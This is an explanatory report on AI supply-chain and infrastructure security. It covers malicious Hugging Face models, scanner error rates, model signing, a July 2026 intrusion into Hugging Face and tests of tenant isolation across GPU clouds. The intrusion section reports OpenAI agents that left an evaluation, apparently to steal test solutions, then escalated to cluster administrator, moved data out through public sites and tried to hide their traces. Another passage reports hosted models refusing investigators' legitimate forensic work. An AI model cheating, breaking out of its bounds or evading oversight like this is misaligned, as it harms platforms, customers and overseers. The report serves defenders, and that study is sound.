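Scanning a smaller group of repositories reduces the number of false alarms. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark's scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories. A scanner with the same error rate that checked only those would raise about 226 false alarms, and one alarm in 46 would be real.

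The true number of malicious repositories is probably higher than five. Malspark's method looks for poisoned templates and hidden data, and Hugging Face had removed JFrog's 13 repositories two days before the scan. The count also depends on the definition of malicious. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 malicious templates, a rate about six times Malspark's. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub* (2026) describes 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that advertised fake game cheats and led visitors to malware. Those pages needed no model, so a scan of model files would miss them. If Hugging Face had 500 malicious repositories instead of 5, about one alarm in eight would be real, a much higher share, but most alarms would still be false.

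An error rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Siddiq and colleagues ran four code-checking tools on the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of them. The tool with the highest rate mostly flagged a common and usually harmless way of checking assumptions in code. Another, which searches for traces of known malware, flagged 2,562 repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a marker of a 3D drawing format. Some of the tools also look for careless programming, so not all of their flags are mistakes, but very few pointed to an actual attack.

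In 2024 JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden when loaded, and called 10 of them "truly malicious", according to HITB (2024). Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers and curious users.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners Hugging Face uses. With the site's permission, they uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones several weeks after the flaws became public.

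| Files uploaded | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers chose difficult files, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary uploads. The two malicious files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face displayed the lack of a finding as a clean result. The pickle scanner missed a malicious pickle file because the file's name ended in ".skops", but caught the same file when the name ended in ".pkl". The two harmless files labelled "Unsafe" contained a feature that can carry code but in this case did nothing. Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any scanner gives, so each new scanner can catch more attacks but also adds its own false alarms.

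Hugging Face's pickle scanner, Picklescan, checks files against a list of dangerous functions, but ReversingLabs reports that researchers at another company found unlisted functions that could also run code. ReversingLabs also found broken malicious pickle files that Picklescan could not scan properly. A broken file can still do damage because Python carries out its steps in order and may reach the malicious one before the error.

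### What the numbers mean for a site and for a team

If checking an alarm takes half an hour, 3,270 false alarms would take one person about 41 working weeks. Hugging Face would need to do this only once for its existing models. It gained about 1.2 million repositories between January and late November 2026, or around 3,600 a day. At the same error rate, these would produce three or four false alarms a day. A small team could handle that, even with some extra work for files that change after upload, but an error rate of 5% would produce 180 a day.

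The site should therefore be slow to delete repositories automatically, since it would delete about 650 harmless ones for every malicious one. A second check can help if its mistakes have different causes from the first scanner's. For example, it could examine the account, since Mir2k's was new and had a dozen empty repositories, which a scanner of file contents would not consider. If the second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about 33 false alarms would remain beside the five real ones.

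Checking templates may be easier than it looks from these numbers, because most models reuse someone else's template. Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, nearly nine in ten of them GGUF, and only around 2,600 had distinct templates. A site could compare each template with known ones and have people read only the new ones. It would have to check the template inside the file, because Pillar Security has also shown that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one.

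If a team downloaded twenty models at random, the chance of getting at least one of Malspark's five would be about 1 in 33,000, while the chance of at least one false alarm would be 2%. Only about one alarm in 650 would be real, so the team should not assume from an alarm that it has been attacked. It can choose a different model instead, which takes little effort. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%, and the team would probably start ignoring alarms.

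A clean result gives the team little information, because the chance that a given model was malicious was already tiny. The choice of publisher matters more. All five of Malspark's models were versions advertised as "uncensored", meaning without the usual refusals, and came from accounts with no established reputation. The risk is much higher than 1 in 33,000 for a team that downloads such models, and lower for one that downloads only from the original developers.

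### What a signature proves

To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Users can then check that the files match the list and that the signature belongs to the expected publisher. This protects them if someone changes a file in transit or in storage, or takes over the site, provided in the last case that the key is kept elsewhere. A takeover is a realistic risk. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the company's own systems in July 2026.

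A valid signature does not show that files are harmless. LiteLLM's malware was signed, and Mir2k could have signed both of its models. Hugging Face's verified badges for organisations have the same limit, because they confirm identity and involve no security audit. Signing would have helped against the fake OpenAI repository, but only for users who knew to expect OpenAI's signature and checked for it before running the script.

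Third parties often convert a developer's model to the GGUF format, which changes every file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever converts the model can sign the new version, but users then have to trust them. A provenance record like those for software packages could identify the original model, though someone would have to repeat the conversion to confirm it.

A signature also has to cover the right files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng left the model untouched but tampered with a settings file and the wrapper, the script that prepares prompts and formats answers. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings file held values computed from the marker and from the wrapper's text. The wrapper altered the model's answers only when both values matched, so someone who examined either file alone would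 have had trouble seeing what the two did together. In the tests, the alterations were harmless, such as an added banner.

The researchers tried this with fifteen models. On the five they studied most closely, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100% of cases without any defence. It still appeared in 73 to 80% after a scan of the settings file, 71 to 78% after a scan of the wrapper, 68 to 76% with a filter that looks for suspicious text, and 75 to 82% with a signature that covered the model but not the other two files.

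These percentages are hard to interpret. Signing the model does not affect the wrapper, so it is unclear why it reduced the rate at all, and the differences between the defences may mean little. The attack as built also needs a secret key on the machine where the wrapper runs, and someone who only publishes files could not normally put one there. But regardless of the percentages, the wrapper is a program that verifying the model does not check.

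Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack. This is true if the original developer signs the bundle and someone else tampers with it afterwards. If the attacker publishes and signs a new bundle, every file will match the signature, and only users who require the original developer's signature will notice.

Checking signatures takes time because the program must read every byte. The GGUF repositories in Malspark's scan hold 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. The check usually runs on the CPU, which becomes a bottleneck when a system loads data straight from storage into the GPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the check to the GPU. It hashes many blocks of a model or dataset at once, combines the results into a single value and compares that value with the one the publisher signed. Gan and Ghodsi measured speeds orders of magnitude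 higher than with a CPU-based method. Because the check happens as the data enters the GPU's memory, it can also catch a file altered after download. Like slower signature checks, it does not show whether the publisher is honest.

### Limiting what a model can reach

None of the five sites that Siddiq and colleagues studied runs a model's custom code in isolation for the user, so the team that loads the model has to isolate the code. The malware in JFrog's case collected passwords and keys from the container it ran in, as well as the token the container used to access its Kubernetes cluster. It would have found little to collect in a container without these credentials.

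The malicious code sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firm's network monitoring would show only traffic to a familiar site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. Both measures are settings that a team makes once, and they work equally well regardless of the number of models. Reading each publisher's Python files before turning on "trust_remote_code" has to be repeated for every model and every new version.

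Teams can also pin a model to an exact version, as they would a software package. Anyone who had pinned the earlier version would not have received Mir2k's later template, though the hidden program would still have been on their disk. Programs that run GGUF models can use a template the team has reviewed in place of the one in the file. For agents, it is more important to prevent them from running commands on a machine that holds real accounts, since a hidden instruction can only make an agent do what it is already able to do.

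The developers of GGUF loaders could remove one place where attackers can hide data by rejecting files with extra data after the weights, as the safetensors loader does. This would take one change to each loader, and nobody would have to judge whether a file looks suspicious, but it would protect only people who update. Digregorio and colleagues found that even after Keras released a fix for the first flaw they found, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

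## Untrusted data in a shared cluster: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A malicious model file mainly endangers the people who download it, but the platform itself is often the first to open a dataset. Hugging Face shows previews of uploaded datasets, lets visitors search them and converts them to a common format. This lets people see what is in a huge dataset without downloading it, but programs inside Hugging Face's own cluster have to read whatever strangers upload. In July 2026 an intruder used these programs to get into the company's production systems, which run its live services.

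### Why reading data can be as risky as running code

The uploader of a dataset also writes a configuration that specifies where the data files are and how to read them. A worker, a program that takes jobs from a queue, follows this configuration to load the data, so the uploader controls part of what the worker does. If the loading software has a flaw, a configuration can make it open private files or run the uploader's commands with the worker's full permissions. Supporting many formats makes flaws more likely, because each format needs its own code.

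Teams tend to guard this work less closely than their software builds. One likely reason is that a bad build goes straight to customers, as LiteLLM's did, while a bad preview seems to affect only a web page. The usual safeguard for builds, requiring two people to approve each release, is also impractical for datasets on a site where anyone can upload at any time. Processing workers also need storage and databases, so it is convenient to run them close to both. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, concludes that platforms now have to treat data and models as a "first-class attack surface".

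### From one worker to several clusters

The intruders were OpenAI models that had left an internal evaluation. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, according to a summary of its 27 July timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of their actions. The daily figures and times below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of the same timeline.

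| Day (UTC) | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Control of a node by 19:53, a place on the company's private network at 21:23, administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up; last action at 14:14, after Hugging Face cut access |

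The intruder entered production on Saturday, so it took less than a day to get from one worker to control of several clusters.

It used two flaws in the same loader. The first let a dataset read files from the worker's machine. This exposed the worker's source code and its environment (the settings a program receives when it starts), which included passwords and tokens. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses the loader could visit, but the restriction did not cover local files. The security company Elastic notes that this restriction had defeated earlier attempts. The second flaw let a dataset run code in the worker's container.

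After that, the intruder relied mostly on credentials. It obtained the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service, an internal address where programs on a rented machine can request that machine's identity. It also started a container with access to its host's files, which gave it control of the node, and then spread to eleven nodes. It found a signing key for identity tokens among the cluster's secrets, so it could issue itself valid tokens.

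The intruder made the largest jump at 22:43 on Saturday, using one stolen credential to gain administrator control of several internal clusters. The clusters shared a connector, and a setup error had put its account in a group with unrestricted rights. noze argues that these identity mistakes did more damage than the software flaws, which seems right, since the flaws alone would have exposed only one worker.

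### What the intruder reached

Hugging Face found that the intruder had opened five customer datasets and read records of searches on the dataset service. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the test. The company found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the figure of five datasets covers only customer content and is easy to misread. The intruder also read an internal database, collected service credentials and entered a small number of source code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the intruder opened one secret object that held 136 keys. The intruder also reached 181 devices through the private network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, adds that the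 agents ran code on 41 production servers, had full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's network records showed no bulk copying of the database. This makes a large theft unlikely, but small amounts of data could have left unnoticed.

Customers could do little about this. Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but only the company could isolate its workers or correct the connector's rights.

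### Where each defence would have acted

Hugging Face has described what failed and some of what it repaired. Any claim about how much each defence would have changed the outcome is an inference from the order of events.

The earliest place to stop the intrusion was the worker. Hugging Face closed both flaws, but loaders will have others. A platform can plan for this by running each conversion in a short-lived virtual machine that contains only the uploaded files, while a separate program outside it collects the result and writes it to the database. With this design, the first flaw would have exposed nothing of value, and the second would have given the intruder control of only a short-lived virtual machine. To get further, the intruder would have needed another flaw, in the hypervisor or in the program that collects results.

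SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises isolating systems in which AI agents write and run code, with no path to production credentials or the open internet. Dataset workers should have the same isolation. Every job then needs more memory and time to start, but staff don't have to judge whether a dataset is safe, so their work barely grows with the number of uploads.

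The next defence is to remove standing credentials, which are available to a program whether or not its current job needs them. If the worker's environment had held no secrets, the first flaw would have exposed source code but no login credentials. Blocking access to the metadata service would have kept the intruder from obtaining the node's identity, even after it could run code. noze reports that Hugging Face now blocks containers across the cluster from reaching the metadata service, but did not before the incident.

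Making credentials expire would have helped less here than at LiteLLM, where a leaked key still worked after 136 days. On Saturday the intruder averaged more than five recorded actions a minute, so it could have taken about 320 actions before a one-hour token expired. Expiry also does little against an intruder that can sign new tokens. No ordinary workload should have been able to reach the signing key.

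Through admission control, Kubernetes can also check each request to start a container and reject those that ask for too many privileges. A rule against access to the host's files would have blocked the container that the intruder used to take over a node on Saturday evening. Hugging Face tightened its admission rules after the incident. But such a rule would not have corrected the excessive rights of the connector's account, and an intruder using that account could probably have changed the rules, much as LiteLLM's attacker switched off the protection on the release repository. A regular automatic search for accounts with unrestricted rights would have found the connector's account. Such a search takes little effort because very few accounts should have those rights.

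Network limits slowed the intruder but did not stop it. When it found direct outbound traffic blocked, it used an open relay hosted on Hugging Face's platform. It also sent commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites, more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests, and datasets on Hugging Face. A filter that blocks sites with bad reputations would have let this traffic through.

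A worker that could contact only its storage and the program collecting its results would have had none of these routes. The intruder's key to the private network carried a label meant for build automation, and narrower rules for that label could have blocked access to most of the 181 devices.

An alarm helps only after something has gone wrong, but the times in the table show how much a quick response could have prevented. Cutting off the intruder an hour after it took over the node at 19:53 would have stopped it 30 minutes before it joined the private network and 110 minutes before it gained administrator rights. Instead, it continued until Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend on-call cover costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so it is relatively expensive for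 small firms.

Most of the intruder's 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Weak barriers are less useful against an intruder that can keep trying after so many failures. The earlier formula for components, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, where p is the chance that each one does. If p were 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 7,677 attempts, the number of actions recorded on Saturday, would be above 99.9%.

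Real attempts are not independent, and many of those actions were not attempts to break through anything. Even so, an agent that can keep trying variations may get past a barrier that usually works, but it cannot find a credential that isn't there.

### How AI-assisted triage found the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate signs of an attack from routine activity in the records from its security tools. The company says several such signs together revealed the intrusion.

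Combining signs of an intrusion reduces false alarms, just as a second check on flagged model files does. A worker may start an unusual program or read many credentials for harmless reasons, but it will rarely do both on the same day unless something like a software update causes both.

AI-assisted triage found the intruder, but only after the attack had spread beyond one cluster. noze reports that several security tools produced signals, but that Hugging Face's systems did not connect them or raise their priority enough while the attack was spreading.

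Elastic recommends watching for a few outcomes that are hard for an intruder to avoid, such as a data-processing worker starting a command shell, or a program collecting credentials that are then used from an unusual place. Elastic also replayed the intrusion through its own AI product, which linked the alerts into one attack. This is weak evidence that the product would have caught the real intruder, because Elastic built the replay from public reports and mock data after the attack was known.

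Responders could also have inferred from some of the behaviour that they were dealing with an AI agent. The agent repeated actions that had already succeeded, and followed skilled moves with malformed commands. Elastic treats these patterns as clues for investigators, and advises against blocking activity on that basis alone.

After detection, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had touched. While stopping the attack, it recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. Reading 17,600 actions at one minute each would take one person more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours, where such work usually takes days.

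The intruder had also encrypted much of its traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the encryption key. A company that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would leave the others usable.

### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

The team first tried to do this analysis with hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

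Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even without the refusals. Using a hosted model would have put logs that referred to stolen credentials on another company's machines while Hugging Face was still finding out which credentials to replace.

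Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The problem also affects more routine work. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, from The Batch, reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request by The Batch's team for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker.

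Providers still have good reason for such refusals. A victim and someone who wants to reuse malicious code may send identical requests to decode it and explain how it works. If a provider accepted every claim to be responding to an incident, attackers would make that claim too.

The intrusion also shows what capable models can do with fewer safeguards. For the test, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and left out the filters that normally block high-risk hacking (OpenAI, 2026). Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face wrote that no usage policy had bound the attacker. This turned out to be true because OpenAI had removed the safeguards for a test, not because a criminal had got past them. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

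Hosted models' refusals give only limited protection, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. How much they protect depends partly on how much more an attacker could do with the hosted models than with the best open-weight ones.

Providers can reduce the conflict by giving fuller access to defenders whose identity they have verified. OpenAI accepted Hugging Face into its programme for verified defenders after the incident. The work grows with the number of defenders, because the provider has to check each organisation and watch for stolen accounts. Firms also have to apply before they need help.

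The SANS Internet Storm Center advises firms to test their AI tools on real malicious material in advance and to keep a local model available. A firm without suitable hardware could run one on rented GPUs, but would have to trust the cloud provider with the attack data.

### What "verified clean" can mean

On 16 July, three days after the intruder's last action, Hugging Face announced that its software supply chain, meaning its container images and published packages, "was verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), it made the weaker claim that it had found no evidence of tampering. The stronger claim matters to everyone who installs the company's software, including the Transformers library, even if they keep no data on the site.

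The check was necessary because the intruder had gained write access to source code through a compromised GitHub application. noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes to the code, its branches or the automated workflows. The published images and packages also matched their expected hashes.

Matching hashes are convincing only if the intruder could not also change the list of expected values. Like the signature on LiteLLM's October release, they also cannot be used to detect a build that started from tampered source code. Hugging Face's review of its source code reduces much of that risk, so the two checks together are much stronger than either alone.

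The intruder opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code, to see how the build system would react, so the review's finding probably means that no unauthorised change became part of the released software. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* uses that narrower wording.

Any such check also depends on which records survive. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation published on 25 September, draws on public evidence about what it describes as a swarm of 700 agents. It reports that they searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and tried to remove traces of their work. Missing log entries could hide what an intruder read. A change to source code is harder to hide, because developers usually have their own copies of the code's history, and a rewritten version would not match them.

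Hugging Face could get stronger evidence by rebuilding its packages from reviewed source code on new machines and comparing the results with the published files. This works only if the build produces identical files each time. An outside team could repeat the comparison without relying on the company's logs.

Even a perfect check covers only software that has already been published. The intruder downloaded private code, which may reveal flaws that someone could use later, and any stolen credential the company overlooked would still work. OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation and shut down the research prototype involved, so deliberate misuse is less likely than after a theft by criminals. But the agents moved data through public websites, where strangers might have found some of it, so Hugging Face still had to replace the exposed credentials.

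## Breaking tenant isolation: tests of 25 GPU clouds

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to find two flaws before they could run code in the company's cluster. Tenants of a GPU cloud pay to run code on the provider's machines, so tenant isolation has to hold against people who already have that access.

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, extensively tested tenant isolation on 32 clusters from 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the results.

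### How SemiAnalysis tested

The testers looked only for weaknesses that were already public, in some cases for more than three years. They usually compared a program's version with the oldest version free of known flaws, or checked whether a setting was correct. They also built working demonstrations of some weaknesses. Hosted models refused to help with much of that work, as they had refused Hugging Face's investigators, so the testers wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models. Little of this required rare skill, and another tenant could have done the same.

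At various providers the testers saw information about other tenants, read other tenants' data and took control of machines that ran their containers. The information belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. At one provider the testers ran commands inside another tenant's environment, using a second account that the provider had set up for the test.

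SemiAnalysis gives no count of providers for most of these faults, so the tests don't show how common they are. The most serious result occurred at one of the 25 providers. Even if the 25 were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share of about 0.1% to 20%. The count of one is also a minimum, because the testers sometimes stopped after confirming a fault.

SemiAnalysis sells research and rates GPU clouds, and its article advertised the next edition of the ratings, so the firm gains from alarming results. The article names almost no provider, so outsiders cannot check most of the findings. The providers supplied the clusters, and a provider that knows it will be rated has good reason to supply a good one. That would make the results look better than normal, although one provider blamed its faults on the rush to get machines ready for the test. The takeover of another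 tenant is the best-supported finding, because the company behind the software involved has published an account that agrees with it.

### The layers that separate tenants

Two tenants can meet in many places besides the machine that runs their programs.

| Layer | What should separate tenants | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and the software that starts containers | Containers that could take over their host |
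| Virtual machine | The hypervisor | Breakouts on some shared servers |
| Cluster control plane | A control plane and nodes for each tenant | Tenants sharing both |
| Ethernet network | A virtual network for each tenant | No virtual networks |
| InfiniBand network | Keys that define groups of machines | Other tenants' machines visible |
| Storage | Permissions on each tenant's volumes | Servers that did not enforce them |
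| Management ports | A network that tenants cannot reach | Networks open to tenants |
| Network cards with their own computer | A mode that locks out the server's administrator | A card reachable from the server |
| Monitoring | Permissions in the database | One key that could read every tenant's records |

Ethernet is the ordinary network that connects machines to each other and to the internet. A provider can divide it into virtual networks by labelling each tenant's traffic, so that one tenant's machines cannot reach another's. Some providers relied on firewalls alone, which leaves tenants exposed if one rule is wrong.

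InfiniBand is a faster network that lets many GPU machines work on one model together. It uses partition keys to restrict communication to machines in the same partition. One provider had created a partition for its tenant but left the default partition active. A standard diagnostic tool then listed 532 machine names and connection points, including those of other customers. The testers stopped there, so they showed that a tenant could map the network but did not test whether it could read other customers' data.

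At a second provider, the tenant's four nodes belonged both to their own partition and to the default one, which held every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 machines but could not get their own four to reach each other. This was the cluster prepared in a rush, and the provider had also left out the key that stops an unauthorised machine from changing network devices' settings. The failed connections were a visible sign of a fault, but a partition that is too open usually works well for the customer, who has no reason to complain.

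Some storage servers did not enforce the rules on which tenant could open each volume (a tenant's section of the storage), and some providers had put storage on the physical network beneath the tenants' virtual networks, where customers could reach it directly.

Most servers also have a management port, which connects to a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Staff use it to restart or reinstall a machine even when its operating system has failed. A tenant who can reach that port may be able to bypass everything the operating system enforces, so tenants should have no route to it.

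### The computer inside the network card

NVIDIA's BlueField cards connect servers to a network, and each has its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use the cards to run each tenant's firewall and virtual network. This takes work off the server's main processor and puts the security controls on a separate computer, where the tenant should be unable to access them.

In its default mode, however, the card gives the server's administrator trusted access, including a private connection to its internal computer. This is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but a tenant who rents a whole physical machine usually has administrator rights on it, so the default mode gives this access to the person the card is meant to restrain. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this connection and found it open on at least one machine. They do not report taking over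 a card.

An altered card could also affect the next customer. When a tenant leaves, the provider normally wipes the server's disk and reinstalls the operating system, but this doesn't remove the software stored on the card. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the connection. Providers can turn it on during each machine's automatic set-up and reinstall the card's software between tenants, which adds little work for staff however many machines they have.

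### A dashboard that separated customers only on screen

One provider used Grafana, a program that displays measurements, to show tenants how their machines were performing. It stored all tenants' measurements in a single Prometheus database. When the testers first opened their dashboard, they saw their own four nodes and also somebody else's machine. The provider had misconfigured an access token, and the testers reported the mistake.

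They then found that the dashboard fetched its measurements with a key that could read every tenant's records, and that only the display limited each customer to its own. A tenant who took the key and queried the database directly could read everything. The testers did so and found records from AI research institutions, banks, telecoms companies and the intelligence agency of the country where they were testing.

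The records showed how busy each GPU was, the names of projects, the space used in each directory, the number of requests to customers' models and statistics from firewalls. Some concerned customers of companies that resell the provider's GPUs. Nanos and colleagues do not list prompts or model weights among the data, so the leak was less serious than access to the machines would have been. But a competitor could have learned what a lab was working on and how much of its hardware was idle. An attacker could also have used the records to choose a target, because they revealed other tenants' administration pages, which the testers thought might have a known flaw.

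The provider should have enforced permissions in the database, giving each tenant a separate key that could read only that tenant's records. A provider can create such a key automatically when a customer signs up. With these keys, a mistake in the dashboard would have shown a tenant an empty chart instead of another tenant's machine. Only the provider could make this change, and no tenant could have discovered the problem by checking its own settings.

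Tenants can expose the same kind of data themselves. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing GPU measurements on the internet without a login. The servers covered over 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organisations. At the GPU cloud Voltage Park, 71 servers were running the NVIDIA monitoring program involved, and the company said customers had installed it on all of them. Its security team contacted those customers, although the usual division of duties did not require it to notice their mistakes.

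The program also had a flaw that let outsiders crash it. Lava at first blamed the people who had set the program up, but then reproduced the behaviour with NVIDIA's unmodified official container. NVIDIA could therefore protect hundreds of customers at once by changing what it shipped.

### Small faults in a shared control plane

The takeover of another tenant happened at a provider that used vCluster, an open-source program that divides one Kubernetes cluster into several virtual ones. Each tenant gets what looks like its own cluster, with its own control plane. The provider had chosen a mode called Shared Nodes, in which the tenants' containers still run on the same machines. Another mode, Private Nodes, gives each tenant its own machines.

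The testers first noticed that they could see the names other tenants had given to parts of their clusters, the labels on nodes and details of the physical machines. That was only a leak of descriptions, but it told them that they shared machines with strangers. They went on to find four more faults:

- Machines passed from one tenant to another without a fresh installation.
- The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the program that manages GPUs for every node.
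- The rule that should have blocked traffic between tenants by default did not work properly.
- The kubelet, the program on each node that starts containers when the control plane tells it to, had an address on the public internet.

Any one of these weaknesses alone might have done little harm. Old software with a known flaw is much less dangerous if other tenants can't reach it, and software they can reach may still be safe if it is up to date. Together, the weaknesses gave Nanos and colleagues three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run commands in its containers. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and used it on their second account.

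One of the real tenants on the same cluster sold access to open-weight models, directly and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. An attacker who used the same weaknesses against that company could have read its customers' prompts and might have changed the models' answers. Many programmers now let AI agents run commands without asking first, so a false answer could have made an agent install malware on a programmer's machine. The testers did not attack the company, but the access they had supports this inference. The company's customers had no contract with the GPU cloud and probably did not know its name.

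The provider took several months and repeated reminders to fix the cluster. Most of the repair consisted of updating vCluster and following its instructions.

vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts the findings and blames the configuration. Its documentation tells operators to use Private Nodes whenever tenants need strong isolation, and intends Shared Nodes for teams inside one company. A separate control plane stops tenants from interfering with each other's settings, but it does nothing about a container that escapes on a machine two tenants share. CoreWeave once used Shared Nodes for its customers too, before it spent years building its own Kubernetes service.

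vCluster sells software for setting up the stronger arrangement, so its advice to adopt it is also a sales pitch. SemiAnalysis gives the same advice in its rating criteria. vCluster also concedes that Private Nodes are not enough without separate networks, and that "no boundary survives misconfiguration". Private Nodes would not have updated the old software or removed the kubelet from the internet.

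The reply is weaker as a defence of the product's design, because a warning in the documentation protects only tenants whose provider reads and follows it, and tenants cannot see which mode their provider chose. vCluster attributes the choice to how fast new providers are building, and adds that an isolation model is easy to choose at the start and hard to change later. To change it, a provider that already has paying customers on shared nodes must find extra machines and move every customer's work.

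### Why a flaw from 2025 still worked in 2026

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to a machine's GPUs by running a small helper program on the host before each container starts, with the host's highest privileges. In versions affected by the flaw CVE-2025-23266, the helper accepted certain settings from the container's image, and one of them could make it load code from that image. Anyone allowed to start a container from their own image could therefore run code as the host's administrator.

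NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.8 by preventing such settings from reaching the helper. The testers prepared an image with harmless code that recorded whether the helper had loaded it. The helper still loaded the code at several providers in 2026.

Each GPU node has its own copy of the toolkit, so the fix must be installed on every node, which may mean interrupting the customer's work. Nanos and colleagues report that only a handful of the providers automatically tracked security announcements, while most updated on a fixed schedule of a month or longer. A monthly schedule would explain a delay of weeks but not of a year. On the affected machines, the schedule must have left out the toolkit, or nobody was following it.

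Larger providers also ran outdated software. Microsoft's Azure, which has one of SemiAnalysis's higher ratings, had a current toolkit in its Kubernetes service but ran NVIDIA drivers older than the recommended minimum in two environments. In another comparison, an unnamed provider with a lower rating failed all four checks, which covered NVIDIA's computing software, two programs that run containers, and network card firmware. An old version number is a warning sign that a tenant can check for in minutes, though it does not prove that an attack would work, because a particular set-up may not use the vulnerable feature.

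Some platforms ran each container inside a virtual machine. On these platforms, the test code escaped the container and gained administrator access to the virtual machine, but it would have needed another flaw, in the hypervisor or the physical host, to reach other tenants. On a platform that separated tenants only by containers, the same code would have controlled a machine shared with other tenants.

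The testers did not try to break out of the outer virtual machine, so the tests do not show how strong it is. The extra layer still helps, because an attacker needs an exploitable flaw in each layer at the same time. A provider that never installs updates loses most of that benefit, since flaws in both layers may stay unpatched for months.

### Virtual machines fail too

In October 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine, published the results of a million-dollar challenge to break that isolation. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes how Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai broke it with specially made network packets.

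Each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory. At an assumed 10,000 packets a second, that would be more than a gigabyte an hour, although an attacker would still have to find something useful in it. Yibelo demonstrated the leak on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed the host with two packets and took full control of it. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown access to a customer's files or secrets, and there is no known use of the flaw in a real attack.

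The flaw, called PwnEscape or CVE-2026-99999, was in the host's Linux kernel, in the code that handles network traffic. A virtual machine has its own kernel for most purposes, but its packets still pass through the host's. Virtual machines therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, the host code that a tenant can attack. Yibelo's firm found no mistake in Vercel's configuration and considered its protection better than normal. Vercel pointed out that almost every large cloud depends on the same part of Linux.

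Linux developers corrected the flaw with one small, deliberately partial change that adds a check in five places. Each provider then has to install the new kernel on every host. Customers can't fix the flaw themselves, because updating the kernel inside their own virtual machine doesn't change the host's kernel.

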